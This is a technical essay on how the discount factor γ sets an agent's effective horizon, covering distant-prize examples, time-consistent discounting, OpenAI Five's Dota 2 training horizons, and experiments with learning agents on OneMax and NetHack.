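When the distance is uncertain, the searcher averages the weights of the possible distances, and that average can be very different from the weight of the average distance. Suppose the prize is either 100 or 1,900 steps away, with equal probability. The average distance is still 1,000 steps, but the prize is worth 183 instead of 0.043, nearly all of it from the nearer possibility. If each step has a reward of −1, the exact maximiser starts searching with an expected gain of about 120 and gives up if it hasn't found the prize after 100 steps.

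### A date comes nearer by itself

The prize can also arrive at a fixed time, instead of being at a place the agent has to reach. Suppose it arrives at step 1,000 wherever the agent is, provided the agent has done 100 steps of work by then, each with a reward of −1. Doing the work immediately would contribute −63.4 to the discounted return, and the prize would add only 0.043. Idling for 900 steps and then working for 100 has a small positive value at step 0, about 0.036, which grows to 303 by step 900. The exact maximiser therefore idles for 900 steps, as if it were ignoring the prize, then works for 100 and collects it.

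Even if the agent can put the work off, it never begins a task that takes 300 steps. It would have to start by step 700, when the discounted prize is worth 49 and the discounted penalties for the work total 95. The longest task it will take on is 238 steps, the same length as the longest journey it will make.

A date also doesn't help if the agent has to give up reward early to enter for the prize. The most it would give up is 0.118 at step 100, 6.6 at step 500, 366 at step 900 and 990 at step 999. If entries close at step 100 and entering means giving up 0.2, the agent stays out and gets nothing at step 1,000. The relevant delay is between the agent's last chance to enter and the prize's arrival.

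A prize at a fixed location gets no closer while the agent waits. An agent that stays put 1,000 steps away faces the same choice again at the next step, so an exact maximiser that prefers to stay now will prefer to stay then too, and may never leave. If something moved it to within 238 steps of the prize, it would walk the rest of the way on its own.

Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, give an example in which staying away for ever is plainly a poor result. A robot stands at position 0 on a line, with its goal at position 5. Each move from position x costs x + 1, so reaching the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, after which the robot pays nothing more. It can also push against the end of the line at position 0, which costs 1 per step for ever. Without discounting, the cost of staying is infinite. With discounting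 it is 1/(1−γ), and the robot never leaves if

1/(1−γ) < 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴

At γ = 0.9 the cost of staying is 10 and the cost of going is 11.4, so the robot stays. The break-even value of γ is about 0.916, where the mean horizon is 12 steps. A robot with a mean horizon of 11 steps therefore never reaches a goal 5 steps away. Whether a goal lies within the mean horizon does not by itself determine whether the robot pursues it.

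Georgiev and colleagues prove that whenever a robot can either reach a goal or go round in circles, some combination of costs and discount factor makes circling optimal. They conclude that discounting is dangerous in robotics, and that designers should minimise the actual cost in time, energy or money. They concede that a careful choice of γ could avoid the problem. In their example, any γ above 0.916 avoids it. A γ close enough to 1 also works whenever circling has a positive cost at every step, because the discounted cost of circling grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

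Whether staying is a mistake depends on why the designer chose γ. If γ = 0.99 represents a real 1% chance of breaking down at each step, the robot has only a 0.004% chance of surviving a journey of 1,000 steps, and it is right to stay. If the designer picked 0.99 only because the algorithm needed a number below 1, nothing in the robot's environment justifies staying. *Why wait?* (2026), which compares discounting in biology, economics and machine learning, makes a similar distinction. An agent is better off reducing discounting that is psychological, but it may be unable to control discounting that comes from hazards in the environment.

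A designer can't solve the problem for every task by picking a high γ. Hutter remarks that for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a longer one, and gives the example of a horizon of 5, which is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. The break-even condition shows why, since it always gives a distance shorter than R/c, the distance at which an undiscounted agent would break even. With a prize of 1,000 and a cost of 1 per step, an agent with γ = 0.99 turns down every journey from 239 to 999 steps long, though each would bring in more than it cost. A higher γ narrows this range, but a larger prize widens it again by making longer journeys worthwhile.

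Hutter also cites results on bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options whose average rewards it doesn't know. For any γ below 1, the policy with the highest expected discounted return can settle permanently on an inferior option. Trying another option means giving up some reward now, while what the agent would learn increases its reward only gradually. The agent can't gain that knowledge by waiting, just as it can't reach a prize in a fixed place by waiting.

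### Why the agent never changes its mind

An exact maximiser with geometric discounting doesn't come to regret putting off a distant reward, though a person who puts off a long journey year after year may. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) points out that, under geometric discounting, the relative importance of rewards in two future periods stays the same as the agent approaches them. For γ = 0.99, a reward at step 1,000 counts 0.00012 times as much as one at step 100, whether the agent compares them at step 0 or at step 99, even though its effective horizon moves forward with it.

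This is a narrow sense of having no regrets. The agent that refused to give up 0.2 at step 100 would give up as much as 990 for the prize at step 999. If it could go back and decide again with the same weights, it would still refuse, since the prize was worth only 0.118 at step 100. Without discounting, it lost 1,000 to save 0.2. Consistency guarantees that the agent carries out its plan, but not that the plan is good by any other standard.

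Lamont and colleagues tested a planner without this consistency by giving it hyperbolic discounting, under which the weight of a reward falls as 1/(1+κd) with its delay d. This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out. With κ = 1.8, the planner planned at every step to take the 4 now and then make six moves to the prize, but at the next step it took the 4 again. It did this for 200 steps and earned 792, while the best policy earned 33,000. Under geometric discounting, they found no step at which the planner departed from its previous plan, for any γ they tried.

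Some inconsistent agents start toward a reward and then give up. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) describes a student with a "present bias" of 1/2, who counts all later costs and rewards at half their size. Suppose finishing a course brings a reward of 16 but costs 1 now and 10 later. The student starts, because 1 + 5 is less than 8, but drops out when faced with the cost of 10, because 10 is more than 8. An exact maximiser with geometric discounting would never give up partway to a reward at a known distance. In the main example, the value of continuing from n steps away is 1,100 × 0.99ⁿ − 100, which rises with each step the agent takes toward the reward.

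A window of fixed length with equal weights can also make an agent procrastinate. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that can claim a reward once, at any time. The reward starts at 1/2, then rises to 2/3, 3/4, and so on towards 1. An agent that counts only the current step and the next always finds it better to wait one more step, so it never claims the reward. An agent with geometric discounting stops when the next increase no longer makes up for the delay. For γ = 0.99, it claims either 9/10 after eight steps or 10/11 after nine, which have equal discounted value. Planners that look ahead to a fixed depth avoid this problem if they also discount rewards within that depth. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often use a fixed depth without discounting, but that this seems to cause serious problems only rarely.

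A consistent agent can still wait forever. If a prize that the agent could take at any time grows by a constant percentage per step, the comparison between taking it and waiting is the same at every step, so an agent that starts out waiting "waits forever", as *Why wait?* puts it. With γ = 0.99, the agent never collects a prize that grows by more than 1.01% per step. If the prize instead grows by a fixed amount per step, *Why wait?* shows that the best time to collect it is one divided by the discount rate, or about one mean horizon after it started growing. For γ = 0.99, collecting after 99 steps is exactly as good as collecting after 100. This is one of the few decisions for which 1/(1−γ) gives the actual step at which collecting becomes better than waiting.

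Removing discounting altogether can make the problem worse. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent that earns l days of holiday for every √l days of continuous work. Two days of work earn four days off, and a hundred earn ten thousand. If the agent lives for ever and doesn't discount, it never takes a holiday, because working longer always improves the ratio of holiday to work. With γ = 0.99, the best single round is 19 days of work followed by 361 days off. Discounting gets the agent to stop working, but as Hutter points out, only by introducing an arbitrary time scale of 1/(1−γ).

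*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) credits the economist Robert Strotz with showing in 1955 that only geometric discounting with a constant factor is time-consistent. Lattimore and Hutter show that this holds only if the weights depend on delay alone. An agent is also consistent if it gives each calendar date a fixed weight and keeps those weights, up to a common multiple, as it ages. Such an agent can become more far-sighted over time and eventually set out for a distant prize that it at first put off. Suppose step t has a weight of 1/(t(t+1)), a rule that Hutter favours, and the prize is 2,000 instead of 1,000, which makes the journey worthwhile. The agent then plans from the beginning to stay at home until about step 1,780 and walk the 1,000 steps after that, whereas with γ = 0.99 it would never go.

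### When nothing nearer is at stake

In all these cases, the agent refuses to go only because it would lose reward by going. If the journey carries no penalty and staying home brings no reward, the choice is between 0.043 and 0, and the exact maximiser sets out at once. It would do the same if the prize were 100,000 steps away, where its weight has 436 zeros after the decimal point. Any positive value, however small, is enough when the alternative is zero, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes none of the agent's choices.

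*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a general form of this. In a deterministic environment where one state pays 1 and every other state pays 0, the same policies are optimal for every γ. They take the quickest route to the rewarding state, because a reward reached sooner has more weight whatever γ is.

van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a learning program on a chain of 50 states, with rewards only at the two ends. Moving left is best in every state, for every γ. When the program stored a separate value for each state, it performed well at all the discount factors they tried. When it shared estimates between neighbouring states, it failed at low ones. Tiny differences in value don't explain the failure by themselves, since making the rewards 100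 times larger changed little. Instead, van Seijen and colleagues blame the way those differences vary in size from state to state. Even exact calculation has a limit in practice. A computer that stores numbers in the usual 64 bits rounds 0.99ⁿ to zero once n passes about 74,000.

γ affects the choice again when success is uncertain. Suppose the agent can take a safe route of 1,000 steps to the prize, or a route of 900 steps that reaches it only 40% of the time and otherwise yields nothing. Neither route has penalties along the way. At γ = 0.99, the gamble is worth 0.047 and the safe route 0.043, so the exact maximiser gambles. Both outcomes are many mean horizons away, but arriving one mean horizon (100 steps) sooner still makes up for a success rate as low as 37%. At γ = 0.999, the exact maximiser takes the safe route.

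A distant prize determines the agent's choice if the nearer rewards are the same whichever action it takes, even if they aren't zero. In the main example, the agent refuses to travel 1,000 steps because travelling gives a reward of −1 per step and staying gives 0. If staying also gave −1 per step, the agent would set out immediately. Similarly, the searcher in the olfactory study incurs a penalty at every step until it finds the source. Its best policy is the one that maximises E[γᵀ], regardless of the size of the prize.

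The prize of 1,000 can therefore change the agent's choice between two plans only if their discounted returns from all other rewards differ by no more than 0.043. An agent that can earn about 1 per step has a total return of about 100, and in most such tasks its choices routinely change that total by more than 0.043. The prize doesn't affect those choices, although its weight is never zero. It decides only the rare near-ties, such as whether to destroy the only road to the prize when doing so adds nothing to the agent's other rewards. If destroying the road added 0.05 to the agent's discounted return from those rewards, the agent would destroy it. But if a task's only reward comes at the end, that reward decides every choice that affects it.

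## OpenAI's Dota 2 agent and a horizon measured in minutes

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base, and the first team to destroy the main building in the other's base wins. OpenAI trained a program called OpenAI Five to play the game, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 decisions for the program. Even at the longest horizon used in training, a win 20,000 steps away had only about 4% of its full weight at the first move. Rewards for gold, kills and destroyed towers come much sooner, and they had far more influence on early play.

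### Converting γ to game time

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second, and OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, so one step lasts 0.133 seconds. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, convert the mean horizon to game time by multiplying it by the length of a step:

H = T/(1−γ)

Each step lasts T = 0.133 seconds. For γ = 0.9997, the mean horizon is 3,333 steps, so H is 444 seconds, or 7.4 minutes. For γ = 0.998, the mean horizon is 500 steps, or 67 seconds.

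A blog post by OpenAI (2018) gives shorter times for the same two values. In the earlier training run it describes, the developers gradually raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which the post reports as a change from 46 seconds to five minutes. These times are half-lives, which are about 0.69 times as long as mean horizons, so the figures in the post and the paper are consistent.

The run that produced the winning program began on 30 June 2018, five days after the post, and its mean horizon rose from 60 to 840 seconds (14 minutes). The final value is 1.9 times the 7.4 minutes that the same formula gives for γ = 0.9997. Comparing it with the five-minute half-life in the post makes the increase look nearly threefold.

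A horizon in seconds is also easier to report accurately than a value of γ so close to 1. Berner and colleagues give γ = 0.9993 for a horizon of 180 seconds, but that rounded value corresponds to 190 seconds.

The table uses unrounded values of γ to calculate the weight, at the first move, of a reward 20,000 steps later.

| γ | Mean horizon | Half-life | Weight of a reward 20,000 steps away | Where the developers used it |
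|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 67 seconds | 46 seconds | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | Start of the run in the 2018 post |
| 0.99926 | 3 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | Baseline for later experiments |
| 0.9997 | 7.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 0.25% | End of the run in the 2018 post |
| 0.99984 | 14 minutes | 9.7 minutes | 4.2% | End of the run that beat the champions |
| 0.99996 | 60 minutes | 42 minutes | 48% | A test with a reward only for the result |

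Raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 changes it by less than 0.2%, but at the start of the game it makes a win at the end count about 600 trillion times as much. The win's weight at the start also depends on how long the game lasts. The two games against the champions lasted about 38 and 21 minutes, so with a horizon of 14 minutes, the win had 6.5% of its full weight at the start of the longer game and 23% at the start of the shorter one.

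### Rewards between the first move and the win

OpenAI Five's reward for winning was neither huge nor its only reward, either of which could have made winning decisive despite a weight of 0.25%. Berner and colleagues list rewards of 5 for a win, 2.25 for destroying one of the enemy's outermost towers, 6 for a barracks and 0.006 for each unit of gold. Each hero (the character a player controls) loses 1 for dying. Killing an enemy hero has a separate reward of −0.6, because the gold and experience it brings already earn a lot.

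The developers made two adjustments that affect the comparison. They subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's own, so the difference between winning and losing is 10 instead of 5. They also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of game time. Heroes grow much stronger during a game and collect more reward later, so without this correction training would have concentrated on the later stages.

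We can use these figures to compare the value, at the first move, of winning rather than losing with the value of destroying an outer tower ten minutes into the game.

| Mean horizon | Winning instead of losing, 20,000 steps away | Destroying an outer tower, 10 minutes away |
|---|---|---|
| 67 seconds | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.00017 |
| 7.4 minutes | 0.025 | 0.35 |
| 14 minutes | 0.42 | 0.66 |

At a horizon of 7.4 minutes, the tower is worth 14 times as much as the result of the game. Even at 14 minutes, the result is worth only about as much as landing the final blow on one creep, one of the weak computer-controlled soldiers that both sides constantly send out. A hero earns about 0.4 for that blow, including the gold and experience. By the end of training, the team shared all its rewards equally, so each hero received a fifth of that, and the result was worth about five creeps.

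These comparisons also overstate the weight of the win, because they compare certain victory with certain defeat. If an opening move raises the chance of winning by one percentage point, the result contributes a hundredth of the figure in the table. An agent that exactly maximised discounted reward would choose an opening move for its effect on the result only when the alternatives were almost equal in gold, experience, towers and other nearer rewards.

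Late in the game, the reward for the result comes to dominate. Five minutes before the end of a 45-minute game, with the horizon at 7.4 minutes, winning instead of losing is worth 5.1. Destroying one of the most valuable towers then is worth about 0.6, because the correction for game time has reduced its reward of 4.5 by 87%.

Pursuing nearer rewards can still lead to a win because each stage of the game prepares for the next. Gold buys items that make a hero stronger, stronger heroes destroy towers, and a team that has destroyed the towers can attack the enemy's base. An early move therefore only has to improve the next few minutes of play. The players who designed the rewards linked early play to winning by choosing things that people who know the game generally consider good.

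This connection is not guaranteed to hold. Potential-based shaping adds intermediate rewards in a way that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Berner and colleagues loosely modelled their rewards on it, but they say its guarantee does not apply to those rewards. An agent that exactly maximised discounted reward with a horizon of a few minutes would probably choose an opening that brought in more gold and towers, even if it lost more games.

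OpenAI found a bug in the rewards that gave the program a large penalty for reaching level 25, although a higher level makes a hero stronger. A version with this and several other bugs still beat good amateur players, so the rewards did not have to match the real goal exactly. A mistake affecting the first few minutes of every game might have done more harm.

Winning also influenced early play through the developers' decisions. They rated versions of the program with TrueSkill, a system that estimates skill from wins and losses. When they gave the program control of a new action, they introduced it gradually and reverted if the program's rating fell. An early mistake that lost the game counted fully toward the rating, however long the game lasted. The rating could therefore help the developers correct for some shortcomings of the discounted return, but it only showed which versions were better,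 not which moves.

### How learning carries information backwards

To maximise its rewards, the program had to learn which moves led to them, and it couldn't wait for each game to finish before learning. In an early version, the program played a whole game before the learning algorithm used the data. By then, the data could be several hours old, and the policy that produced it was thousands of updates out of date. Berner and colleagues found that updates based on such data were often useless or harmful, so they switched to sending data after every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play.

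Such a short piece of a game contains few of the rewards that fall within a horizon of several minutes. The neural network that chooses the moves therefore also learns to estimate the expected discounted return from the current situation, and the algorithm uses the estimate at the end of a piece in place of the rewards that came later.

The algorithm relies on these estimates even within a piece. A setting called λ determines how quickly it shifts from the actual rewards after a move to the estimate of later rewards. With λ = 0.95, it uses about 1/(1−λ) = 20 steps of actual reward on average, or 2.7 seconds. (The paper prints the formula as 1/λ, which would be about one step.) A horizon of 7.4 minutes is more than 160 times as long, so nearly all of the program's long-range learning depended on good estimates.

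The network first learns which situations just before the end of a game tend to earn the winning reward. Its estimates for those situations then serve as targets for slightly earlier ones, and over many games this process continues back towards the start. Each step back multiplies the contribution of the win by γ. Accurate estimates let the program learn from a distant reward without observing it directly, but they don't make that reward count for more.

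OpenAI Five also estimated its probability of winning, with no discounting. Berner and colleagues trained this estimate on the same short pieces of play. If a piece included the end of the game, the training target was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss; otherwise it was the network's own prediction at the end of the piece. They report that the predictions became reasonably accurate and calibrated, even though information about the result had to travel back through an entire game.

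Before play began in the match against the champions, the teams took turns choosing heroes, and a separate program used the predictions to choose for OpenAI Five. After the human team's first choice, OpenAI Five's estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1%. The prediction was not part of the reward, and training to improve it had only a very small effect on the rest of the network. The network could therefore hold useful information about who would win 40 minutes later, even though its opening moves were trained mostly on gains in the next few minutes.

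In its test games, the program often gave up gold it could have collected immediately so that its heroes could gather and attack towers, as professional teams do. OpenAI concluded from this that the program was truly optimising over a long horizon. That is reasonable if "long" means a few minutes. But towers had their own rewards, so this behaviour doesn't show that the program gave up gold to win the game half an hour later.

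The final program was also quicker than human players to use abilities that take a long time to recharge, which humans often save for a better opportunity. Discounting explains little of this difference. With a horizon of 14 minutes, a reward two minutes later keeps 87% of its weight, so a moderately better opportunity would be worth waiting for. Berner and colleagues describe the habit without attributing it to γ.

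### Training on the result alone

To find out how much the intermediate rewards mattered, OpenAI first removed them in a simpler version of the game, with one player on each side. A program rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly than usual, and its progress stalled for a while. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, about the level of a semi-professional player, compared with 90 for the best program trained with intermediate rewards.

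So the intermediate rewards were not essential for learning to play well, at least in this version. The post doesn't give the γ used, so the weight of the result at the first move is unknown. As with the single distant prize, an exact maximiser would play to win even with a low γ, though it would prefer quick wins to slow ones and slow losses to quick ones. Learning to do this is difficult because the agent has to judge every move from one number at the end of the game.

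Berner and colleagues later repeated the test with full teams of five, in a small-scale experiment. They raised the horizon to one hour, longer than an average game, so a result 20,000 steps away had 48% of its full weight at the first move. The program reached a rating of 155. A program following hand-written rules, which could beat beginners but not amateurs, had a rating of about 100 to 105. (The ratings for the two versions of the game are not comparable.)

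The five-player program learned more slowly than one trained with the intermediate rewards. After watching its games, the experimenters judged that it played less effectively at the beginning but had learned to coordinate fights closer to the end. This is what one would expect if information about the result reached late moves first. Discounting alone can't explain the weak openings, because the result was the only reward and still had nearly half its weight at the start of the game.

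The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the one-hour horizon, because the program used for comparison had both intermediate rewards and a shorter horizon of 180 seconds. If only the result had been rewarded, a 180-second horizon would have discounted a win to about four ten-millionths of its full value at the first move of an average game. That value could easily be too small to distinguish from the errors in a learned estimate.

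### Giving a trained agent a longer horizon

In another experiment, Berner and colleagues changed the horizon but kept the intermediate rewards. They took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued training copies of it with horizons of 45, 90, 180, 360 and 720 seconds. They then measured how often each copy beat the original agent. The copy that stayed at 180 seconds was the control for the effect of extra training.

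A win rate is a fair measure here because it isn't calculated using γ. If the experimenters had compared discounted returns, a longer horizon would have produced larger numbers whether or not the agent played better.

Longer horizons led to higher win rates, up to the longest tested (6 and 12 minutes), but the gains shrank as the horizon grew. The experimenters conclude that their algorithm could connect moves with rewards 6 to 12 minutes later. The result supports this, although it doesn't show that the agent made any particular move for the sake of a reward that far away. A 12-minute horizon increases the weight of all rewards beyond the next few seconds, so better decisions about rewards three or four minutes away could account for part of the improvement.

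The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of nearer rewards from the effect of the reward for winning. As the horizon grows from 180 to 720 seconds, the weight of a win 20,000 steps away rises from about 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.5%, and the weight of destroying a tower ten minutes away rises from 3.6% to 43%. An agent that gives more weight to towers will win more games if destroying them helps it win, even if the reward for winning has no effect on its early moves.

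The biggest limitation is that every version started from a skilled agent. This agent could already fight and collect gold, and its value estimates had been trained on a three-minute horizon. A beginner with a 12-minute horizon would have to learn these skills while its estimates of distant rewards were still very poor. Berner and colleagues chose a trained agent because they expected long-range planning from skilled agents but not from new ones. The experiment therefore supports lengthening the horizon during training, but provides little evidence about the best horizon to start with.

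The extra training was also fairly short, at about 2,000 updates of the published network, and the longest horizon tested was 12 minutes. It is unknown whether the gains would have continued with a horizon of an hour or more, and some other learning agents do worse when γ gets very close to 1.

After OpenAI Five beat the champions, the developers trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game and code. This took about a fifth of the computing power used for OpenAI Five. Rerun's horizon rose only from 3 to 6 minutes, but Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, whose horizon had reached 14 minutes. At a horizon of 6 minutes, a win 20,000 steps away has a weight of 0.06%, about a seventieth of its weight at 14 minutes.

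A long horizon was therefore not necessary to play better than the version that beat the champions. This does not show that a shorter horizon is better, because the original program was trained through more than twenty major changes to the game, the network and the code, and Rerun was not. Berner and colleagues count the increase from 6 to 14 minutes among the changes that turned out not to matter, but they also expected Rerun to keep improving, partly because they had not yet raised its horizon to 14 minutes.

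### The same γ with a different step length

The conversion to seconds depends on how often the agent acts. If OpenAI Five had acted on every frame instead of every fourth one, γ = 0.998 would have given a mean horizon of 17 seconds instead of 67. To keep the horizon at 67 seconds, the developers would have had to raise γ to 0.9995. With γ = 0.998, a win has almost no weight at the start of a Dota 2 game, but in chess, which Berner and colleagues say usually lasts 80 moves, it would keep 85% of its weight at the first move.

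OpenAI therefore used seconds to compare its program with earlier ones. The longest half-life in the paper that introduced proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, was 0.5 seconds. It was 4.4 seconds in the Rainbow paper and 46 seconds in the paper *Observe and Look Further*. OpenAI's 2018 run also started with a half-life of 46 seconds, with γ = 0.998. An agent that acted 15 times a second, twice as often as OpenAI Five, would need γ = 0.999 for the same half-life.

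A designer can also start from the desired time and work out γ. Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode*, did this for a simulated engine that burns fuel in detonation waves travelling around a ring-shaped chamber. Their controllers adjust the pressure at which fuel enters, to change the number of waves quickly without making the engine unstable. The experimenters wanted to compare controllers that acted at different intervals, so they set

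γ = 1 − Δt/T_h

where Δt is the time between actions and T_h is the horizon they wanted. This is the Dota 2 formula solved for γ. For controllers that set the pressure separately in 16 sections of the chamber, they kept T_h at 10 units of simulation time, or about half a millisecond in a laboratory engine. As the time between actions increased from 0.25 to 8 units, γ fell from 0.975 to 0.2. Holme and colleagues report that this trained the controllers better than using one γ for all the intervals.

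Their study also shows that γ alone does not determine the horizon's length in time. The controller that set one pressure for the whole chamber and one group of the sectioned controllers both had γ = 0.9, but the first acted every 10 units and the second acted every unit. Their horizons were therefore 100 units and 10 units.

The formula keeps the mean horizon constant, but the spread of weight over time changes with the interval between actions. The first 8 units of time hold 56% of the discount weight when the agent acts every 0.25 units, and 80% when it acts every 8 units, because all the reward from the first action has full weight. Setting γ = e^(−Δt/T_h) would keep these shares almost the same, but at the 8-unit interval γ would be 0.45 and the mean horizon would be 14.5 units instead of 10. For OpenAI Five, the two rules give nearly the same γ because each step is so short compared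 with the horizon.

Controllers with the same horizon in physical time did not all learn equally well. When the sections stayed fixed in the chamber, the success rate of the controllers that set all 16 pressures together fell from 71% with an action every 0.25 units to 8% with an action every unit, and to almost nothing at longer intervals, because the waves moved past the sections too quickly for infrequent actions to follow them. When the sections moved with the waves, the success rate stayed between 73% and 100% at every interval. But acting more often also makes it harder for an agent to work out which decision produced a later reward. An agent that acts every 0.25 units makes 40 decisions within the horizon, compared with two or three for an agent that acts every 4 units.

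## Learning agents whose episodes outlast their horizon

An exact maximiser can act on a reward with a weight of one in a million because it knows every return without error, but a learning agent only has estimates. If the error in those estimates is larger than a distant reward's discounted contribution, the agent can't reliably tell an action that leads to the reward from one that doesn't. Raising γ gives the reward more weight but usually makes the estimates less accurate, so the best γ for a learner can be lower than the one that describes its task.

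### A reward smaller than the error

Suppose γ is 0.99 and an agent receives a reward of about 1 per step whatever it does, so every action has a value of about 100. One action also leads to an extra reward of 1 after 500 steps, which is five effective horizons away. That reward has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, so it raises the action's value from 100 to 100.0066. An agent that maximises value exactly will choose that action.

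Now suppose a learning agent's estimates can be wrong by up to 1, or 1% of the value. The extra reward must exceed 152 to add more than 1 to the action's value. If the agent can overestimate one action while underestimating the other, the extra reward must exceed 304 for the agent to be certain to choose correctly.

A smaller reward still has some influence. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, the agent makes the right choice about 68% of the time when the extra reward is 100, and 50.2% of the time when it is 1.

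More data usually reduces the error, but the computer's arithmetic limits how far. Neural networks often use single-precision numbers, which are spaced about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart just above 1. A reward of 1 contributes less than that once it is about 16 mean horizons away (1,587 steps when γ is 0.99). From 1,656 steps, adding the discounted reward to a value of 1 gives exactly 1. When it is added to a value of 100, where the spacing is wider, it is lost at about 12 mean horizons. A single-precision number can store a much smaller weight on its own, so the loss happens only when the computer adds the discounted reward to a much larger number.

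Many algorithms, including OpenAI Five's, learn the value of a state partly from their estimate for a later state, so an error in the later estimate affects the earlier one. *Short-to-Long* (Che, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2026) calculates the size of this effect along a fixed sequence of states. A change in an estimate k steps away changes the current learning target by that amount multiplied by γᵏ and by another factor that doesn't depend on γ. For a change 32 steps away, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 makes the effect 21.1 times smaller. A lower γ therefore reduces the effects of distant errors and equally distant rewards by the same proportion.

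### Tuning a search algorithm

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, compared values of γ on OneMax, a task whose episodes could be shorter or longer than the mean horizon. Their agents controlled a genetic algorithm, which searches for a hidden string of n bits by altering and recombining its best guess. After each guess, the algorithm receives only the number of correct bits.

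At the start of each round of the search, the agent sees the current score and chooses how many altered copies of the best string to make. Extra copies make an improvement more likely but use more guesses. The agent's reward is the improvement in the score minus the number of guesses in the round. The experimenters judged the finished policies by their average total number of guesses, without discounting.

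The experiments used two kinds of agent. A double deep Q-network (DDQN) estimates the return of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and uses value estimates to guide the adjustments. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, with ten runs for every setting.

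A good policy derived from theory takes about 67 rounds when n is 50 and about 150 when n is 100. With γ = 0.99, the mean horizon is 100 steps, which is long enough for the 67 rounds but not for the 150. At that setting, the best DDQN policies used 1% fewer guesses than the theoretical policy at n = 50, but 8% more at n = 100, 13% more at n = 200 and 37% more at n = 300. With γ = 1, they used 4% to 10% fewer guesses than the theoretical policy at every size.

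The table gives guesses per bit, so lower is better. The theoretical policy uses 5.93 at n = 100 and 6.30 at n = 300, and a near-optimal policy uses 5.31 and 5.75.

| γ | Mean horizon | DDQN, n = 100 | DDQN, n = 300 | DDQN with shifted rewards, n = 100 | DDQN with shifted rewards, n = 300 | PPO with scaled rewards, n = 100 | PPO with scaled rewards, n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.71 | 8.21 | 6.72 | 7.26 | 6.62 | 8.12 |
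| 0.99 | 100 | 6.44 | 8.62 | 5.44 | 5.99 | 6.40 | 8.04 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 5.86 | 7.20 | 5.53 | 6.19 | 6.07 | 7.84 |
| 0.9998 | 5,000 | 5.51 | 6.13 | 5.61 | 6.37 | 6.01 | 8.08 |
| 1 | none | 5.50 | 6.03 | 5.63 | 6.28 | 5.97 | 8.19 |

Nguyen and colleagues overstate the effect of discounting when they explain the first two DDQN columns by saying that the agent almost ignores rewards more than 1/(1−γ) steps away. If every round of a 150-round episode had the same reward, the last 50 rounds would hold 19% of the discount weight at the start, and their share would grow as the episode went on. The late rounds matter because, at n = 100, more than 64% of the rounds come in the later part of the search, where the best number of copies rises quickly.

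The results with shifted rewards are harder to reconcile with this explanation. In these runs, the experimenters subtracted a constant from the reward for every round. This makes the true values lower than the network's initial estimates, so untried actions look better than tried ones and the agent explores more. With γ = 0.99, the agent needed the fewest guesses at every size from 50 to 300, and higher values of γ did worse. In a further test, shifted rewards with γ = 0.99 beat the theoretical policy by 5% at n = 500, where an episode lasts about 400 rounds, or four mean horizons, and by smaller margins at n = 1,000 and n = 2,000. A horizon shorter than the episode evidently didn't prevent the agent from finding a good policy.

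The shift may have helped for a second reason. Most rewards in this task are negative, and discounting favours postponing them. Even an exact maximiser with γ = 0.99 might keep the penalty per round small for too long, like the robot that pushed against the end of its line because leaving carried a large penalty. The shift discourages this by increasing the penalty for each extra round. The experiment can't separate this effect from better exploration.

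Some of the poor performance at γ = 0.99 came from learning, not from the discounted objective. When the experimenters divided all rewards by n, which does not change the optimal policy, the best DDQN result improved from 6.44 to 5.84 guesses per bit at n = 100 and from 8.62 to 6.17 at n = 300. These figures are for the best policy found at any point in training. With scaled rewards, the agent often found a good policy early and then got worse.

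PPO gained much less from a high γ. With the original rewards, its results barely changed. With scaled rewards, they improved as γ rose for n = 50, 100 and 200, although Nguyen and colleagues say the learning curves show no improvement. At n = 300, PPO did best at γ = 0.995. It beat the theoretical policy only at n = 50.

Nguyen and colleagues blame the variance of the returns, which PPO uses more directly than DDQN. They measured this variance among episodes of equal length at n = 100. With γ = 0.99 it stayed near 20 at every episode length, but with γ = 1 it rose steeply with length. They also ran an automatic search over 43 combinations of PPO settings, with γ ranging from 0.8 to 1. The winning combination had γ = 0.986, a mean horizon of only 71 steps. It made learning steadier but produced worse policies than the default settings at every size above 50.

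### A horizon that became too long

NetHack is a dungeon game that takes successful human players 10,000 to 100,000 turns to win. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents for revealing new parts of the game's map. They trained PPO with different values of γ for 8 billion steps, with five runs per setting. PPO's undiscounted return rose with γ up to 0.9995, a mean horizon of 2,000 steps, and collapsed at higher values.

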